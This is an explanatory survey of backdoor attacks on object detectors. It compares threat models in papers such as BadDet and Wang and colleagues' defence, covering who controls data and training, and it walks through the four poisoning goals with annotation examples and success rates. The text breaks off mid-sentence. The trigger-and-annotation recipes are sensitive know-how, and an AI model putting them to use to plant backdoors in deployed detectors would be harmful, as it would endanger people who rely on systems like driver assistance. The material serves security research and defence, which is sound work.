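# Threat models for backdoor attacks on object detectors: poisoned training data and full control of training

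## What an object detector does and what a backdoor adds

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, with a location and a class for each. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and surveillance, robotics and medical imaging use them too. A backdoor attack tampers with a detector's training so that the finished model works normally on ordinary images but misbehaves when a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears in view. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations to 2017. Research on detectors came later, and *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) still described backdoor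 attacks on them as unexplored.

### Boxes, classes, scores and annotations

For each object it finds, a detector returns a bounding box (a rectangle given by four numbers), a class such as "person" or "bus", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To train a detector, somebody has to supply images and annotations, which list the correct box and class for every object of interest. COCO, a standard benchmark, has 118,000 training images, with an average of 7 annotated objects per image and as many as 63 in a single image, according to *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020).

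Training compares the model's output with the annotations and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then adjusts the weights (the model's numerical parameters) to reduce the loss. A detector's loss usually has one term for wrong classes and another for misplaced boxes. Whoever writes the annotations therefore strongly influences what the detector learns to find or ignore.

A predicted box almost never coincides with the annotated one, so the field needs a measure of "close enough". That measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

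$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

If an annotated box and a predicted box both measure 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box sits 50 pixels too far to the right, they share 5,000 square pixels and together cover 15,000. Their intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area covered, is 1/3. If the error is 20 pixels, the areas are 8,000 and 12,000, and the IoU is 2/3. A detection usually counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the annotated box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Only the box with the 20-pixel error meets that threshold.

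That threshold is fairly lenient. A box of the right size can be off sideways by a third of its width and still pass. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, cite earlier work in which human annotators found it surprisingly hard to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye.

### From image to final detections

Most detectors produce far more boxes than there are objects. The first layers of the network turn the image into a coarse grid of features, and later layers predict candidate boxes at every position on that grid. Several candidates usually cover the same object, and a single bus may get dozens of overlapping boxes.

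Detectors usually remove duplicate boxes with non-maximum suppression (NMS). After discarding candidates with very low scores, the procedure keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the best remaining box until every box has been kept or deleted. The boxes it keeps are the final detections. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the scored candidates that enter NMS "pre-NMS predictions". An ordinary user never sees them, but some defences depend on them.

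Detectors reach their candidates in different ways, and the literature sorts them into three families.

**Two-stage detectors** first look for regions that might contain an object and then decide what it is. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard example. Its first stage, a region proposal network, scores nine reference boxes ("anchors", in three sizes and three shapes) at each grid position for whether they contain any object. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels gives roughly 20,000 anchors. NMS at an IoU of 0.7 cuts the resulting proposals to about 2,000, and in the main experiments at most 300 of these go on to the second stage, which assigns classes and refines the boxes. NMS then runs again on the classified boxes, and "pre-NMS predictions" means the predictions before this second run.

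**One-stage detectors** skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes in a single pass. In *You Only Look Once*, the first YOLO paper, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, for 98 candidates. They trained each box's confidence to equal the probability that the box contains an object times the IoU between the box and that object. With so few candidates, NMS mattered less, though it still added 2–3 points of accuracy. Later versions predict many more boxes. YOLOv3 predicts three boxes per cell on three grids of different resolutions, and on COCO each box has 4 coordinates, 1 score for the presence of an object and 80 class scores.

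**Transformer-based detectors** output a fixed-size set of predictions. The original model, DETR, has many more slots than a typical image has objects, and each slot returns either a detection or "no object". Each slot takes as input a learned vector, which Carion and colleagues call an object query. During training, an algorithm matches each annotated object to exactly one slot, and the loss pushes the remaining slots towards "no object". Because training penalises duplicate boxes, the model does not need NMS afterwards.

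The families are now less distinct. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues note in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS, but their new YOLO models can run without it. Backdoor research lags behind new models. Chan and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and in an August 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues tested their defence on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5. Those results may not carry over to a detector without NMS.

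### Measuring accuracy

The standard accuracy score is mean average precision (mAP). For one class, say "bus", the evaluator sorts all the "bus" detections in the test set by confidence and works down the list. At each point, it calculates precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all annotated buses found so far). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision (AP) for that class. The mean over all classes is the mAP, which papers report as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage.

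An mAP score has to come with its IoU threshold. "mAP@0.5" counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. COCO's own score is much stricter because it averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The largest YOLOv3 setting that Redmon and Farhadi list gets 57.9 on mAP@0.5 but 33.0 on COCO's score. Jocher and colleagues report COCO scores of 40.9 to 57.5 for the YOLO26 models, depending on size. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) believe their transformer-based model was the first real-time detector to pass 60.

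Because mAP is an average over classes, it can hide a serious fault in one of them. The PASCAL VOC benchmark has 20 classes, so if a detector's AP for "person" fell from 80 to 0 and nothing else changed, its mAP would drop by only 4 points. When Chan and colleagues measured attacks that make a detector miss objects of one class, the overall mAP hardly changed, so they had to look at the AP of the targeted class instead.

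### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody puts into a model during training and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a small printed pattern or an everyday object, such as the mug that Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used in *DETOUR*.

The usual way to plant one is through poisoned samples, training images to which the attacker has added the trigger. In most attacks on detectors the attacker also rewrites the annotations to show the desired output, for example by deleting the box around a person who stands next to the trigger. (Attacks that leave the annotations alone exist as well. Researchers call them clean-label attacks.)

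The poisoning rate is the share of the training images that are poisoned. Guo and colleagues write it as

$$\alpha = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{poisoned}}|}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{poisoned}}| + |\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}|}$$

where the bars stand for the number of samples in each set. This looks too simple to go wrong, but papers count differently. If an attacker adds 1,000 poisoned copies to 10,000 clean images, the formula gives 9.1%, while dividing by the size of the original dataset gives 10%. A bigger gap opens up between images and objects. With 7 objects per image, an attacker who poisons 10% of the images but alters only one object in each has touched about 1.4% of the objects. Two papers that both state a rate of 10% may therefore describe quite different amounts of tampering.

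With the poisoned samples in place, training minimises a sum of two parts. In the form that Liu and colleagues give for detectors:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{poisoned}}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, \eta(y)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an image, $y$ its true annotations and $\mathcal{L}$ the detection loss. The function $T$ adds the trigger to the image, and $\eta$ replaces the true annotations with the attacker's. In the second sum, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{poisoned}}$ contains the original versions of the images the attacker picked.

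The backdoor becomes conditional because the two sums share one set of weights. In thousands of clean images, a box around each person lowers the loss, while in a few hundred poisoned ones, leaving the box out lowers it. Weights that do well on both groups have to rely on something that separates them, and the trigger does so reliably. This requires no unusual training code, since a trainer who unknowingly uses the poisoned dataset with a standard loss minimises these same two sums together. An attacker who also runs the training can change the loss itself.

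Guo and colleagues give two conditions for a successful backdoor in a classifier, and both apply directly to detectors. The backdoored model must perform about as well on clean test data as a benign model (one of the same kind trained without a backdoor), and it must misbehave as the attacker intended with high probability on triggered inputs. The second condition is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered cases in which the attacker's intended output appears. A backdoored detector's accuracy can differ greatly between clean and triggered inputs. Because not every attempt to plant a backdoor succeeds, Wang and colleagues tested their defence only on backdoored detectors with a mAP@0.5 above 0.6 on clean data and below 0.05 under attack.

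### Two neighbouring attacks

An adversarial example is also an input that makes a model fail, but the attacker does not change the model. They search for a change to the image, often one too faint for people to notice, that exploits a weakness the finished detector already has. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness and picks the trigger before the model is trained. This requires some influence over training and a way to get the trigger in front of the camera later, whereas an adversarial example requires only access at test time.

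Data poisoning can also be used just to make a model worse. An attacker who scrambles enough annotations gets a detector that misses objects everywhere, and the buyer can notice this by measuring mAP on clean images. A backdoored model is designed to pass that test. The two attacks differ in when they do damage. Some backdoors ruin detections across the entire image, but they still count as backdoors because they do this only when the trigger appears.

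### The parts of a threat model

Whether an attack is realistic or a defence is useful depends on what the attacker and defender can do. A threat model sets out assumptions about these capabilities and has four parts.

The attacker's *capabilities* are the things they can change. In Chan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset but has no access to the training, while in Wang and colleagues' model the attacker controls both the poisoned samples and the training process. The attacker's *knowledge* includes what they know about the architecture (the layers, how they connect and the shapes of their parameters), the rest of the training data and any defence in use. Knowledge partly follows from capability, since an attacker who does the training knows every detail of it, while one who only adds images to a public dataset may have to guess which model will be trained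 on them. The attacker's *goals* are what should happen when the trigger appears (a false object, a wrong class, a missing person) and what must stay normal otherwise.

The fourth part is the *defender's position*, meaning what the defender holds, what they can inspect, and when they can act. Papers on detectors differ widely on this. In Wang and colleagues' work, the defender receives a finished model from an untrusted party and examines it before use. They can't see the weights, but they have the pre-NMS predictions, a small set of clean images and a count of how often each class occurs in the training data. The defender in *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) has no training data and can only send images to the model and read the boxes and class scores it returns. This defender could not run Wang and colleagues' test.

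## What the attacker controls: from a few poisoned images to the whole training process

The attacker's degree of control over training determines most of the rest of the threat model, including what the defender can still check. Guo and colleagues organise their survey of attacks on image classifiers by this degree of control, separating full control from partial control. This division does not depend on what the model outputs, so it also applies to detectors.

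### Full and partial control

An attacker with full control trains the detector themselves. They can add poisoned images to the training set and annotate them however they like. They also choose the training algorithm and its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and can replace the standard loss with one that makes the backdoor easier to plant.

Under partial, or data-only, control, somebody else trains the model, and the attacker can interfere only with data collection and perhaps labelling. They might put poisoned images online and wait for a developer to collect them. Guo and colleagues allow that such an attacker may still know the architecture, the loss and the hyperparameters, but *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) and *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object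 Detection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assume the attacker knows none of this.

Guo and colleagues' survey leaves out attackers who edit the weights directly after training and those who change the architecture. They found these methods inflexible and of limited interest.

Some attackers control more than a few poisoned images but less than the whole training process. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists several such cases. Its own backdoor makes a detector overlook anyone wearing a particular T-shirt. An attacker who tampers with a software package that other people use for training can influence the loss without running the training or choosing the data. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model locally and a server combines them. A malicious participant controls one local dataset and one local model, but not how the server combines the models.

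It helps to write training as a function that takes several inputs and returns the weights:

$$\theta = \text{Train}(\mathcal{D},\, \mathcal{L},\, \psi,\, \theta_0;\ \mathcal{F})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the annotated dataset, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, $\psi$ the hyperparameters, $\theta_0$ the starting weights and $\mathcal{F}$ the architecture. A data-only attacker chooses part of $\mathcal{D}$. An attacker with full control chooses everything before the semicolon. An attacker who edits weights can bypass the function and write down any $\theta$ that fits $\mathcal{F}$. If $\Theta$ stands for the set of weights that each attacker could bring about, then

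$$\Theta_{\text{data}} \subseteq \Theta_{\text{full}} \subseteq \Theta_{\text{edit}}$$

A malicious trainer can always add the same poisoned images as an outsider and then train in the ordinary way, and somebody who edits weights can copy the result of any training run. (Being free to write down any weights is different from knowing which ones make a working backdoor, so training is still the usual way to find them.)

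When the attacker controls more of the training process, the defender also has fewer ways to check for a backdoor. An honest trainer who collects data from strangers can inspect it and remove suspicious samples before training. If the attacker trains the model, no one does that check, and the only defender is the user, who can examine the finished model or screen the images going into it. Guo and colleagues call a defence white-box if the user can inspect the model's weights and internal activations. In a black-box defence, the user sees only inputs and outputs.

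### Taking one threat model apart

Wang and colleagues give their attacker full control of training, but they also describe the attack in terms of data poisoning. The attacker adds "a small amount of poisoned data" to the training set, has "full control over both the poisoned samples and the training process", and does not change the model's architecture.

An attacker who can only add a small amount of poisoned data is an outsider, like the one Chan and colleagues have in mind. Wang and colleagues' attacker runs the training and so already decides which images go in. The clause about adding poisoned data therefore gives this attacker no extra power. At most, the word "small" limits how much poisoned data the attacker can add.

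An attacker who controls only the data may not be able to write the annotations for the poisoned images, because the trainer may insist on labelling them. Wang and colleagues' attacker can change boxes and classes at will. A malicious trainer could also do this.

Control over the training process gives the attacker the most power. It covers the loss, the schedule and the starting weights and, in Guo and colleagues' definition of full control, the dataset as well. On a narrower reading, "training process" means only the optimisation and somebody else owns the data, as is the case for the attacker with the tampered software package. The clauses about data are then not redundant, because they add a power the attacker would otherwise lack. The wide reading fits the rest of Wang and colleagues' paper better, though, because their defender receives a finished model from an untrusted third party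 that also had the data.

The requirement to keep the architecture unchanged is the only part of the threat model that restricts the attacker. Somebody who controls the training could otherwise add layers to the network, and Wang and colleagues rule this out so that the backdoored model has the same structure as a benign one. Ma and colleagues impose the same restriction because the customer specifies the architecture when ordering the model. That reason doesn't apply to a model downloaded from a public collection, where the publisher picks the architecture. However, a user who loads the downloaded weights into their own standard copy of Faster R-CNN still enforces the restriction.

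The wording also doesn't rule out weight editing, since an attacker who trains a model and then alters some weights by hand has not changed its architecture. Wang and colleagues made their own backdoored models by training them, and it isn't clear that they had direct editing in mind. Their attacker, then, trains the model and can do anything except change its architecture.

Wang and colleagues' test needs class counts, which may be unreliable if the trainer is malicious. A customer who supplied the training data can check the counts, but somebody who downloads a finished model usually has to rely on its publisher, who may be the attacker. Wang and colleagues defend assuming that the counts are available by noting that many public models come with a description of their training set, and that TrojAI, a model-inspection framework from the US research agency IARPA, supplies such statistics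 with each model. A malicious publisher might falsify the counts, though, while the organiser of an inspection exercise has no reason to.

### Who a small poisoning rate is meant to fool

When the attacker controls only the training data, Guo and colleagues require poisoned samples to look like ordinary ones, because the trainer may check them. They report that after the first attacks in 2017, researchers worked to make triggers less visible and poisoning rates lower for this reason. One of those first attacks, on handwritten digits, used a poisoning rate of 10%, while an attack on face recognition from the same year succeeded with about 0.01%. Wrong labels are easy to spot in a classifier's training set, so an attacker who uses them has to keep them rare.

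Luo and colleagues, who poison 5% of COCO, argue that detection data offers extra cover. Annotators often miss objects, especially in crowded images, so a missing box looks like an ordinary mistake. (Their implementation doesn't quite delete the box. It sets the width and height to zero, and a short script could find every such box.)

If the attacker trains the model, nobody else has to see the dataset, so Guo and colleagues drop the requirement that poisoned data look normal. When nobody inspects the data, the attacker doesn't need a low poisoning rate to hide the poisoned images. Even a customer who supplied the original images must rely on the contractor's account of which images were used in the final training run.

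A low rate could still be useful because poisoning tends to reduce accuracy on clean images, which the buyer can measure. When Luo and colleagues raised the rate, their attack became more effective but the detector's mAP on clean images fell. At 5% the drop was slight, from 37.4 to 36.9 for Faster R-CNN. But this is a constraint on the trained model's accuracy, and Wang and colleagues already state it separately when they require the model to behave normally on clean inputs. The number of images an attacker can poison while keeping accuracy normal will vary by attack.

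Attackers may also poison few images because each one takes work to make. Ma and colleagues filmed volunteers in T-shirts, cut the footage into frames and drew the bounding boxes by hand, leaving out the box for whoever wore the blue shirt that served as the trigger. This gave them about 500 poisoned images, around 3% of the training set. In their scenario a third party does the training, so they can't have kept the number low to get past the trainer. They probably kept it low because of the work involved in making each image.

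Other attackers with full control don't limit themselves in this way. Shin (2024), in *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, trains the detector on clean and triggered versions of the data and gives them equal weight. Leaving aside the part that optimises the trigger, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} 0.5\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, \eta(y)\big)$$

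where $T$ adds the trigger and $\eta$ rewrites the annotations. Both terms run over the whole dataset, so there is nothing small about the poisoned share. Clean accuracy hardly suffered. Across three detectors and three kinds of attack, the largest loss that Shin reports is 1.23 points of mAP@0.5.

*AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) moves even further from using a poisoned dataset. At each training step, the attacker picks some images, adds triggers from a second network trained alongside the detector, and rewrites the annotations to match. The triggers change during training, so there is never a fixed set of poisoned images that someone could count or inspect afterwards.

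The word "small" in Wang and colleagues' statement therefore most likely comes from research on data-only attacks, where a low poisoning rate protects the attacker. It may also describe their experiments, in which the poisoning rate was one of the settings they varied. It doesn't limit what a malicious trainer can do, so a defender shouldn't rely on it.

### What nine papers assume

The table compares the stated assumptions of nine works on detectors. The only one not mentioned earlier is *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), which adds a term to the loss that penalises the detector when it still recognises an object carrying the trigger.

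| Work | Control over the data | Control over the training | Route to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Changes a small portion of the images and annotations | None | Victim trains on a poisoned dataset from the Internet |
| Luo and colleagues | Changes a few images and annotations | None, and no knowledge of loss, schedule or architecture | Third-party data, computing platforms or models |
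| Li and colleagues | Poisons part of the data | None, and no knowledge of loss, training method or architecture | Third-party data, training platforms or model interfaces |
| Ma and colleagues | Adds poisoned images to the customer's data | Available, but used only against Faster R-CNN | Outsourced training, with the architecture set by the customer |
| Shin | Full | Full | Outsourced training, or pretrained models that nobody verified |
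| Lu and colleagues | Full | Full | Download from a model zoo |
| Dunnett and colleagues | Adds triggers and rewrites annotations | Full | Outsourced training, cloud computing or pretrained weights |
| Liu and colleagues | Adds triggers and rewrites annotations | Follows from the routes they describe | Outsourced training, or pretrained models from the Internet |
| Wang and colleagues | Small amount of poisoned data, with full control over it | Full, with the architecture unchanged | Finished model from an untrusted third party |

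Ma and colleagues' threat model allows the attacker to tamper with the loss and the optimisation, but they write that poisoned data alone was enough. This is true of three of the four detectors they attacked (YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet). Poisoned data mostly failed against Faster R-CNN, so later in the same paper they add a loss term and change how the detector selects its training examples. Their successful attack on Faster R-CNN is therefore not evidence of what poisoned data alone can do.

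Chan and colleagues also motivate their work with a stronger attacker than the one they assume. In the introduction, they reason that most users lack the data and computing power to train large models and would like to outsource the job. A contractor would have full control of training, which their threat model rules out. A malicious contractor could carry out the same attack, but the attack requires less control than the introduction suggests.

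Papers add to the confusion by citing *BadNets* for both threat models. In that 2017 work, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoors in image classifiers. Chan and colleagues say that they follow it for an attacker who can only poison the data. Ma and colleagues cite it for a malicious third party that trains a model for a customer and returns it with a backdoor. Both citations are defensible, since an attacker with full control of training may choose only to poison the data, but readers can't tell from the citation alone whether the attacker has access to the training.

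The assumption that the attacker fully controls training seems to have come to detection research from work on classifiers. Shin takes it from two attacks on image classifiers. Lu and colleagues take it from earlier attacks that use one backdoored classifier for many different targets. Dunnett and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker is stronger than those in related work on detectors, but point out that treating training as the attack surface is standard for classifiers.

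Comparisons between attacks can hide these differences. Liu and colleagues compare their attack with BadDet, Twin Trigger, AnywhereDoor and BadDet+ in a table that covers the kind of trigger, the attacker's goals and the conditions under which the trigger works, but not control over training. BadDet and Twin Trigger assume no such control, while AnywhereDoor and BadDet+ assume full control, so an attack may have more ticks in the table partly because its attacker has more control.

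### Attacks should need little control and defences should survive a lot

A data-only attack that works is a threat from more people than one that requires control of training. Anyone who can get images into a dataset can attempt it, and so can any contractor or publisher who trains models, because $\Theta_{\text{data}}$ lies inside $\Theta_{\text{full}}$. An attack that needs a special loss is open only to people who control the training or its code. Luo and colleagues likewise describe data-only poisoning as the hardest setting for the attacker and the one with the most threat scenarios.

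An outside attacker may also have to guess the detector's architecture. Luo and colleagues used the same recipe on three different detectors. On images with triggers, each detector's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was more than 30 points below that of a benign model of the same kind. This suggests that the attacker doesn't have to know the architecture, although Dunnett and colleagues later found that drops in mAP overstate how many objects the attack hides.

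A defence that catches backdoors from a malicious trainer should also catch those from poisoned data alone, since a malicious trainer could have produced the same models. But a defence against poisoned data won't necessarily catch a malicious trainer's backdoors. For example, a method that inspects the training set may work very well against poisoned public images and be useless to somebody who bought a finished model.

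A defence's tests may cover much less than it claims to defend against. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls training, but one of their three main attacks follows BadDet, whose attacker does not alter the training process. That attack accounts for 72 of the 216 backdoored models in their main experiment. Across the backdoored models, they varied the trigger's pattern, size and placement, and the poisoning rate, but an attacker who runs the training has many more choices. Their good results are therefore stronger evidence about the kinds of attack they tested than about malicious trainers in general.

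Dunnett and colleagues show that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a strong backdoor in a detector, and they take this as a further reason to study attackers who control the training. That is reasonable for designing a defence, which should be tested against the strongest attacks available. But the finding is also mildly reassuring about the danger to deployed systems. If strong backdoors require control of the training, fewer people can plant them, and a developer who trains in-house on public data has less to fear than earlier papers on data poisoning alone suggested.

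### How an attacker comes to train somebody else's detector

The most direct way for an attacker to control the whole training process is to be hired to run it by a company that lacks the expertise or computing power to train its own detector. In Ma and colleagues' version, the company supplies the training data, specifies the architecture and gets the trained model back. It gives up control of the training itself, but it still has the original data and can count the classes in it, it knows what structure to expect, and it can hold back some images for testing.

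Somebody who downloads a finished model had no say in its data or architecture, and may know only what the publisher wrote down about its training. Lu and colleagues imagine the attacker distributing such a model through a model zoo, an online collection of trained models that anybody can use.

The third way to plant a backdoor is through pretrained weights. Liu and colleagues say it is common to download a trained detector and fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a smaller dataset for a new task. Attack researchers do this too. Ma and colleagues started their YOLO models from weights trained on COCO to save time, and so did Shin. The attacker fully controls the first round of training but has no control over the fine-tuning, so the backdoor has to survive it.

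Dunnett and colleagues add cloud computing, but renting a machine differs from hiring someone to train the model. The customer normally brings the data and code and starts the training, so the cloud provider or an intruder would have to alter the job while it runs to gain full control. Dunnett and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the attacker controls or subverts the training process. This is a real possibility, but it requires a dishonest provider or an active break-in, whereas a malicious contractor only has to sabotage the training it was hired to do.

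The evidence that these routes are realistic mostly shows that people use them. Dunnett and colleagues say that developers frequently outsource training, run it in the cloud or build on third-party weights, and they cite a practitioner survey that Grosse and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. Such a survey can measure how many organisations are exposed, but not how many suppliers are malicious. To carry out an attack, a supplier also needs a motive and someone who can later put the trigger in front of the right camera.

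None of the nine works in the table, the latest from August 2026, cites a backdoored detector found in real use. When they argue that the threat is realistic, they base the argument on how developers obtain data and models. The researchers built the backdoored detectors in their experiments themselves.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that there are none, because a successfully backdoored detector still does well on clean images, which is what buyers are most likely to test. Ma and colleagues' backdoored YOLOv3 scored 86.14 mAP@0.5 on clean images, compared with 86.19 for the benign model.

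The routes probably differ in how likely an attack is. A contractor who wants to attack a particular company knows where the detector will run, but is identifiable and faces legal consequences if the customer traces an accident back to the model. Someone who uploads weights under a pseudonym risks much less, but can't choose who downloads them or for what purpose, and has to hope that the model ends up somewhere useful where the trigger can also be placed.

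## What the attacker makes the detector do

A detector's output is a list, so an attacker can try to add an entry, change one or remove one. In BadDet, Chan and colleagues defined four goals based on these possibilities, and later papers build on them. Zeng and colleagues, for example, define misclassification, disappearance and generation in much the same way, but treat two of the four goals as one.

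A single image can illustrate all of them. Suppose it measures 640 by 480 pixels and shows two people on the left and a car on the right. The annotation list gives each object's class and then the left, top, right and bottom edges of its box:

- person, 100, 200, 160, 380 (person A)
- person, 200, 210, 260, 390 (person B)
- car, 350, 240, 570, 380

The attacker's chosen class is "person", as in Chan and colleagues' main experiments.

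### The four BadDet goals

Object generation makes the detector report an object that isn't there. The attacker puts the trigger at a random position in the training image and adds a line to the image's list of labels, with the chosen class and a box centred on the trigger. Chan and colleagues used a trigger of 9 by 9 pixels and a box 30 pixels wide and 60 tall. If the trigger's top-left corner is at (300, 60), the new line reads "person, 290, 35, 320, 95" after rounding. The three true lines stay the same. In use, the detector reports a person wherever the trigger appears. Chan and colleagues imagine a self-driving car braking on a motorway for a person who doesn't exist.

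Regional misclassification makes the detector assign a chosen class to an object that carries the trigger. During training, Chan and colleagues put a trigger in the top-left corner of every box that doesn't already belong to that class. They then change the class on the box's annotation line and keep its coordinates. In this example, only the car qualifies, and its line becomes "person, 350, 240, 570, 380". This "person" is 220 pixels wide and 140 tall, so a system that checks the shapes of detections might reject it.

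Global misclassification uses one trigger, in the top-left corner of the image, to change the class of every object. The poisoned annotation list is the same as for the regional attack. The two attacks differ only in the trigger's position and, in images with several objects to relabel, the number of triggers.

Object disappearance makes the detector miss objects of the chosen class. For example, in a training image of two people and a car, the attacker puts a trigger on each person and deletes both people's lines from the annotation file, leaving only the car's.

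| Goal | Where the trigger sits | Annotations after poisoning | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | Nowhere | Person A, person B, car | Two people and a car |
| Object generation | Anywhere in the image | Person A, person B, car, and a new "person" box around the trigger | Three people and a car |
| Regional misclassification | On the car | Person A, person B, and the car's box labelled "person" | Three people |
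| Global misclassification | Top-left corner of the image | Person A, person B, and the car's box labelled "person" | Three people |
| Object disappearance | On each person | Car | A car |

Chan and colleagues call the chosen class the "target class" in all four attacks, which is confusing because it is the class that appears in the generation and misclassification attacks but the class that vanishes in the disappearance attack. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning*, the documentation for a software toolkit that reimplements the four attacks, calls the vanishing class the source class instead. The toolkit's version of regional misclassification can also take a source class, so an attacker could make the detector label cars as people without affecting buses.

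In the poisoned images for disappearance, every person carries a trigger and no person keeps an annotation, so no image shows a triggered person next to an annotated person without a trigger. A detector could fit this data by learning to ignore only the people with triggers, or by learning to ignore all people whenever a trigger is present. Chan and colleagues' test images also have a trigger on every person, so their results don't show which of the two the detector learned. Dunnett and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the trigger on one object at a time.

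### BadDet's results

Chan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on poisoned versions of PASCAL VOC and COCO. They measure the attack success rate differently for each goal. For generation, it is the share of triggers on which the detector reports a "person" with confidence and IoU both above 0.5. For both kinds of misclassification, it is the share of objects other than people whose reported class changes to "person". For disappearance, it is the share of people whose box drops from above 0.5 confidence to below it.

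| Goal | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Object disappearance | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

Generation was clearly the easiest goal, since it worked best despite having the smallest trigger and the lowest poisoning rate (10%, against 20% for disappearance and 30% for the two misclassification attacks). Chan and colleagues attribute this to the detector only having to learn what the trigger looks like, whereas in a disappearance attack the trigger has to outweigh the features of a real person. The order of difficulty among the other three goals is less certain because the settings differed.

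The paper attributes the global misclassification attack's weaker results to distance, since the single trigger may be far from the objects it is supposed to affect. Both the global and regional misclassification attacks did worse on COCO than on VOC, which the paper attributes, for the regional attack, to COCO's many small objects.

A trigger could also hide a person by covering part of them. Chan and colleagues tested for this by running the triggered images through benign models, which lost fewer than 5% of the people. In the backdoored models, the average confidence for the people who vanished was below 0.22, and more than 80% of them scored below 0.15. A user who lowered the reporting threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 would recover fewer than a fifth of them, probably along with many false detections.

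On Faster R-CNN, changing the chosen class from "person" to "sheep" made little difference to the generation and regional misclassification attacks, and global misclassification became more successful. The success rate of the disappearance attack fell from 67.3% to 37.2%. Chan and colleagues conclude that this attack needs more objects of the chosen class. An attacker can only delete sheep from images that contain sheep, and the poisoning rate in this test was 1% instead of 20%. Rare classes are thus harder to hide with this method, though the test doesn't separate the effect of the class from that of the lower poisoning rate.

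These results are for detectors published in 2015 and 2018. In the misclassification figures, an attack counts as successful even if the detector still reports the object's true class in a second box.

### Hiding any object

In Luo and colleagues' untargeted disappearance attack, the attacker no longer chooses a class, and the trigger should hide whatever object it is on. They select objects at random and put a white patch in the centre of each, a tenth of the width and height of the object's box. If they select the car, it gets a patch of 22 by 14 pixels. Its annotation line keeps the class "car" and the centre (460, 310), but the width and height become 0. The lines for persons A and B stay the same, so here the training data do show that the trigger should affect only the marked object.

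The white patches alone did little harm. On test images with triggers, benign models still scored between 35.2 and 39.2 on COCO's mAP, while the backdoored models scored between 7.7 and 13.5.

Dunnett and colleagues found that detectors trained on boxes with no width or height often produce stray boxes near the object, and they think the zero-size annotations are the likely cause. Deleting the annotations instead raised Faster R-CNN's mAP on clean COCO images from 20.4 to 36.6, close to the benign model's 37.0, while the share of triggered objects that vanished fell slightly, from 44% to 40%. Luo and colleagues had reported no such damage to clean accuracy from zero-size boxes. One possible reason for the difference is that Dunnett and colleagues give the original poisoning rate as 25%, whereas Luo and colleagues report 5%.

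The word "untargeted" has a second meaning in this literature. In Lu and colleagues' AnywhereDoor, where the attacker picks the goal when using the trigger, untargeted removal makes every object in the image vanish. Luo and colleagues' attack is untargeted only in that the marked object can belong to any class. Liu and colleagues list six goals: targeted and untargeted versions of misclassification, disappearance and generation. A reader still has to check whether an untargeted attack affects one object or all of them.

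### Disrupting the whole scene

The two attacks in *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) are meant to make the detector useless while the trigger is in view. SPONGE fills the output with false detections, and BLINDING is supposed to leave it empty. In the example, SPONGE would hide the boxes for the two people and the car among many small false ones, while BLINDING would make the detector miss all three. Both are scene-level attacks. Global misclassification also affects the whole image, but it needs a class to change the objects into, while SPONGE and BLINDING need no particular class.

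Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process. This attacker adds triggers to some images and changes the loss, but doesn't alter any annotations. In the notation used earlier for poisoned training, the objective is

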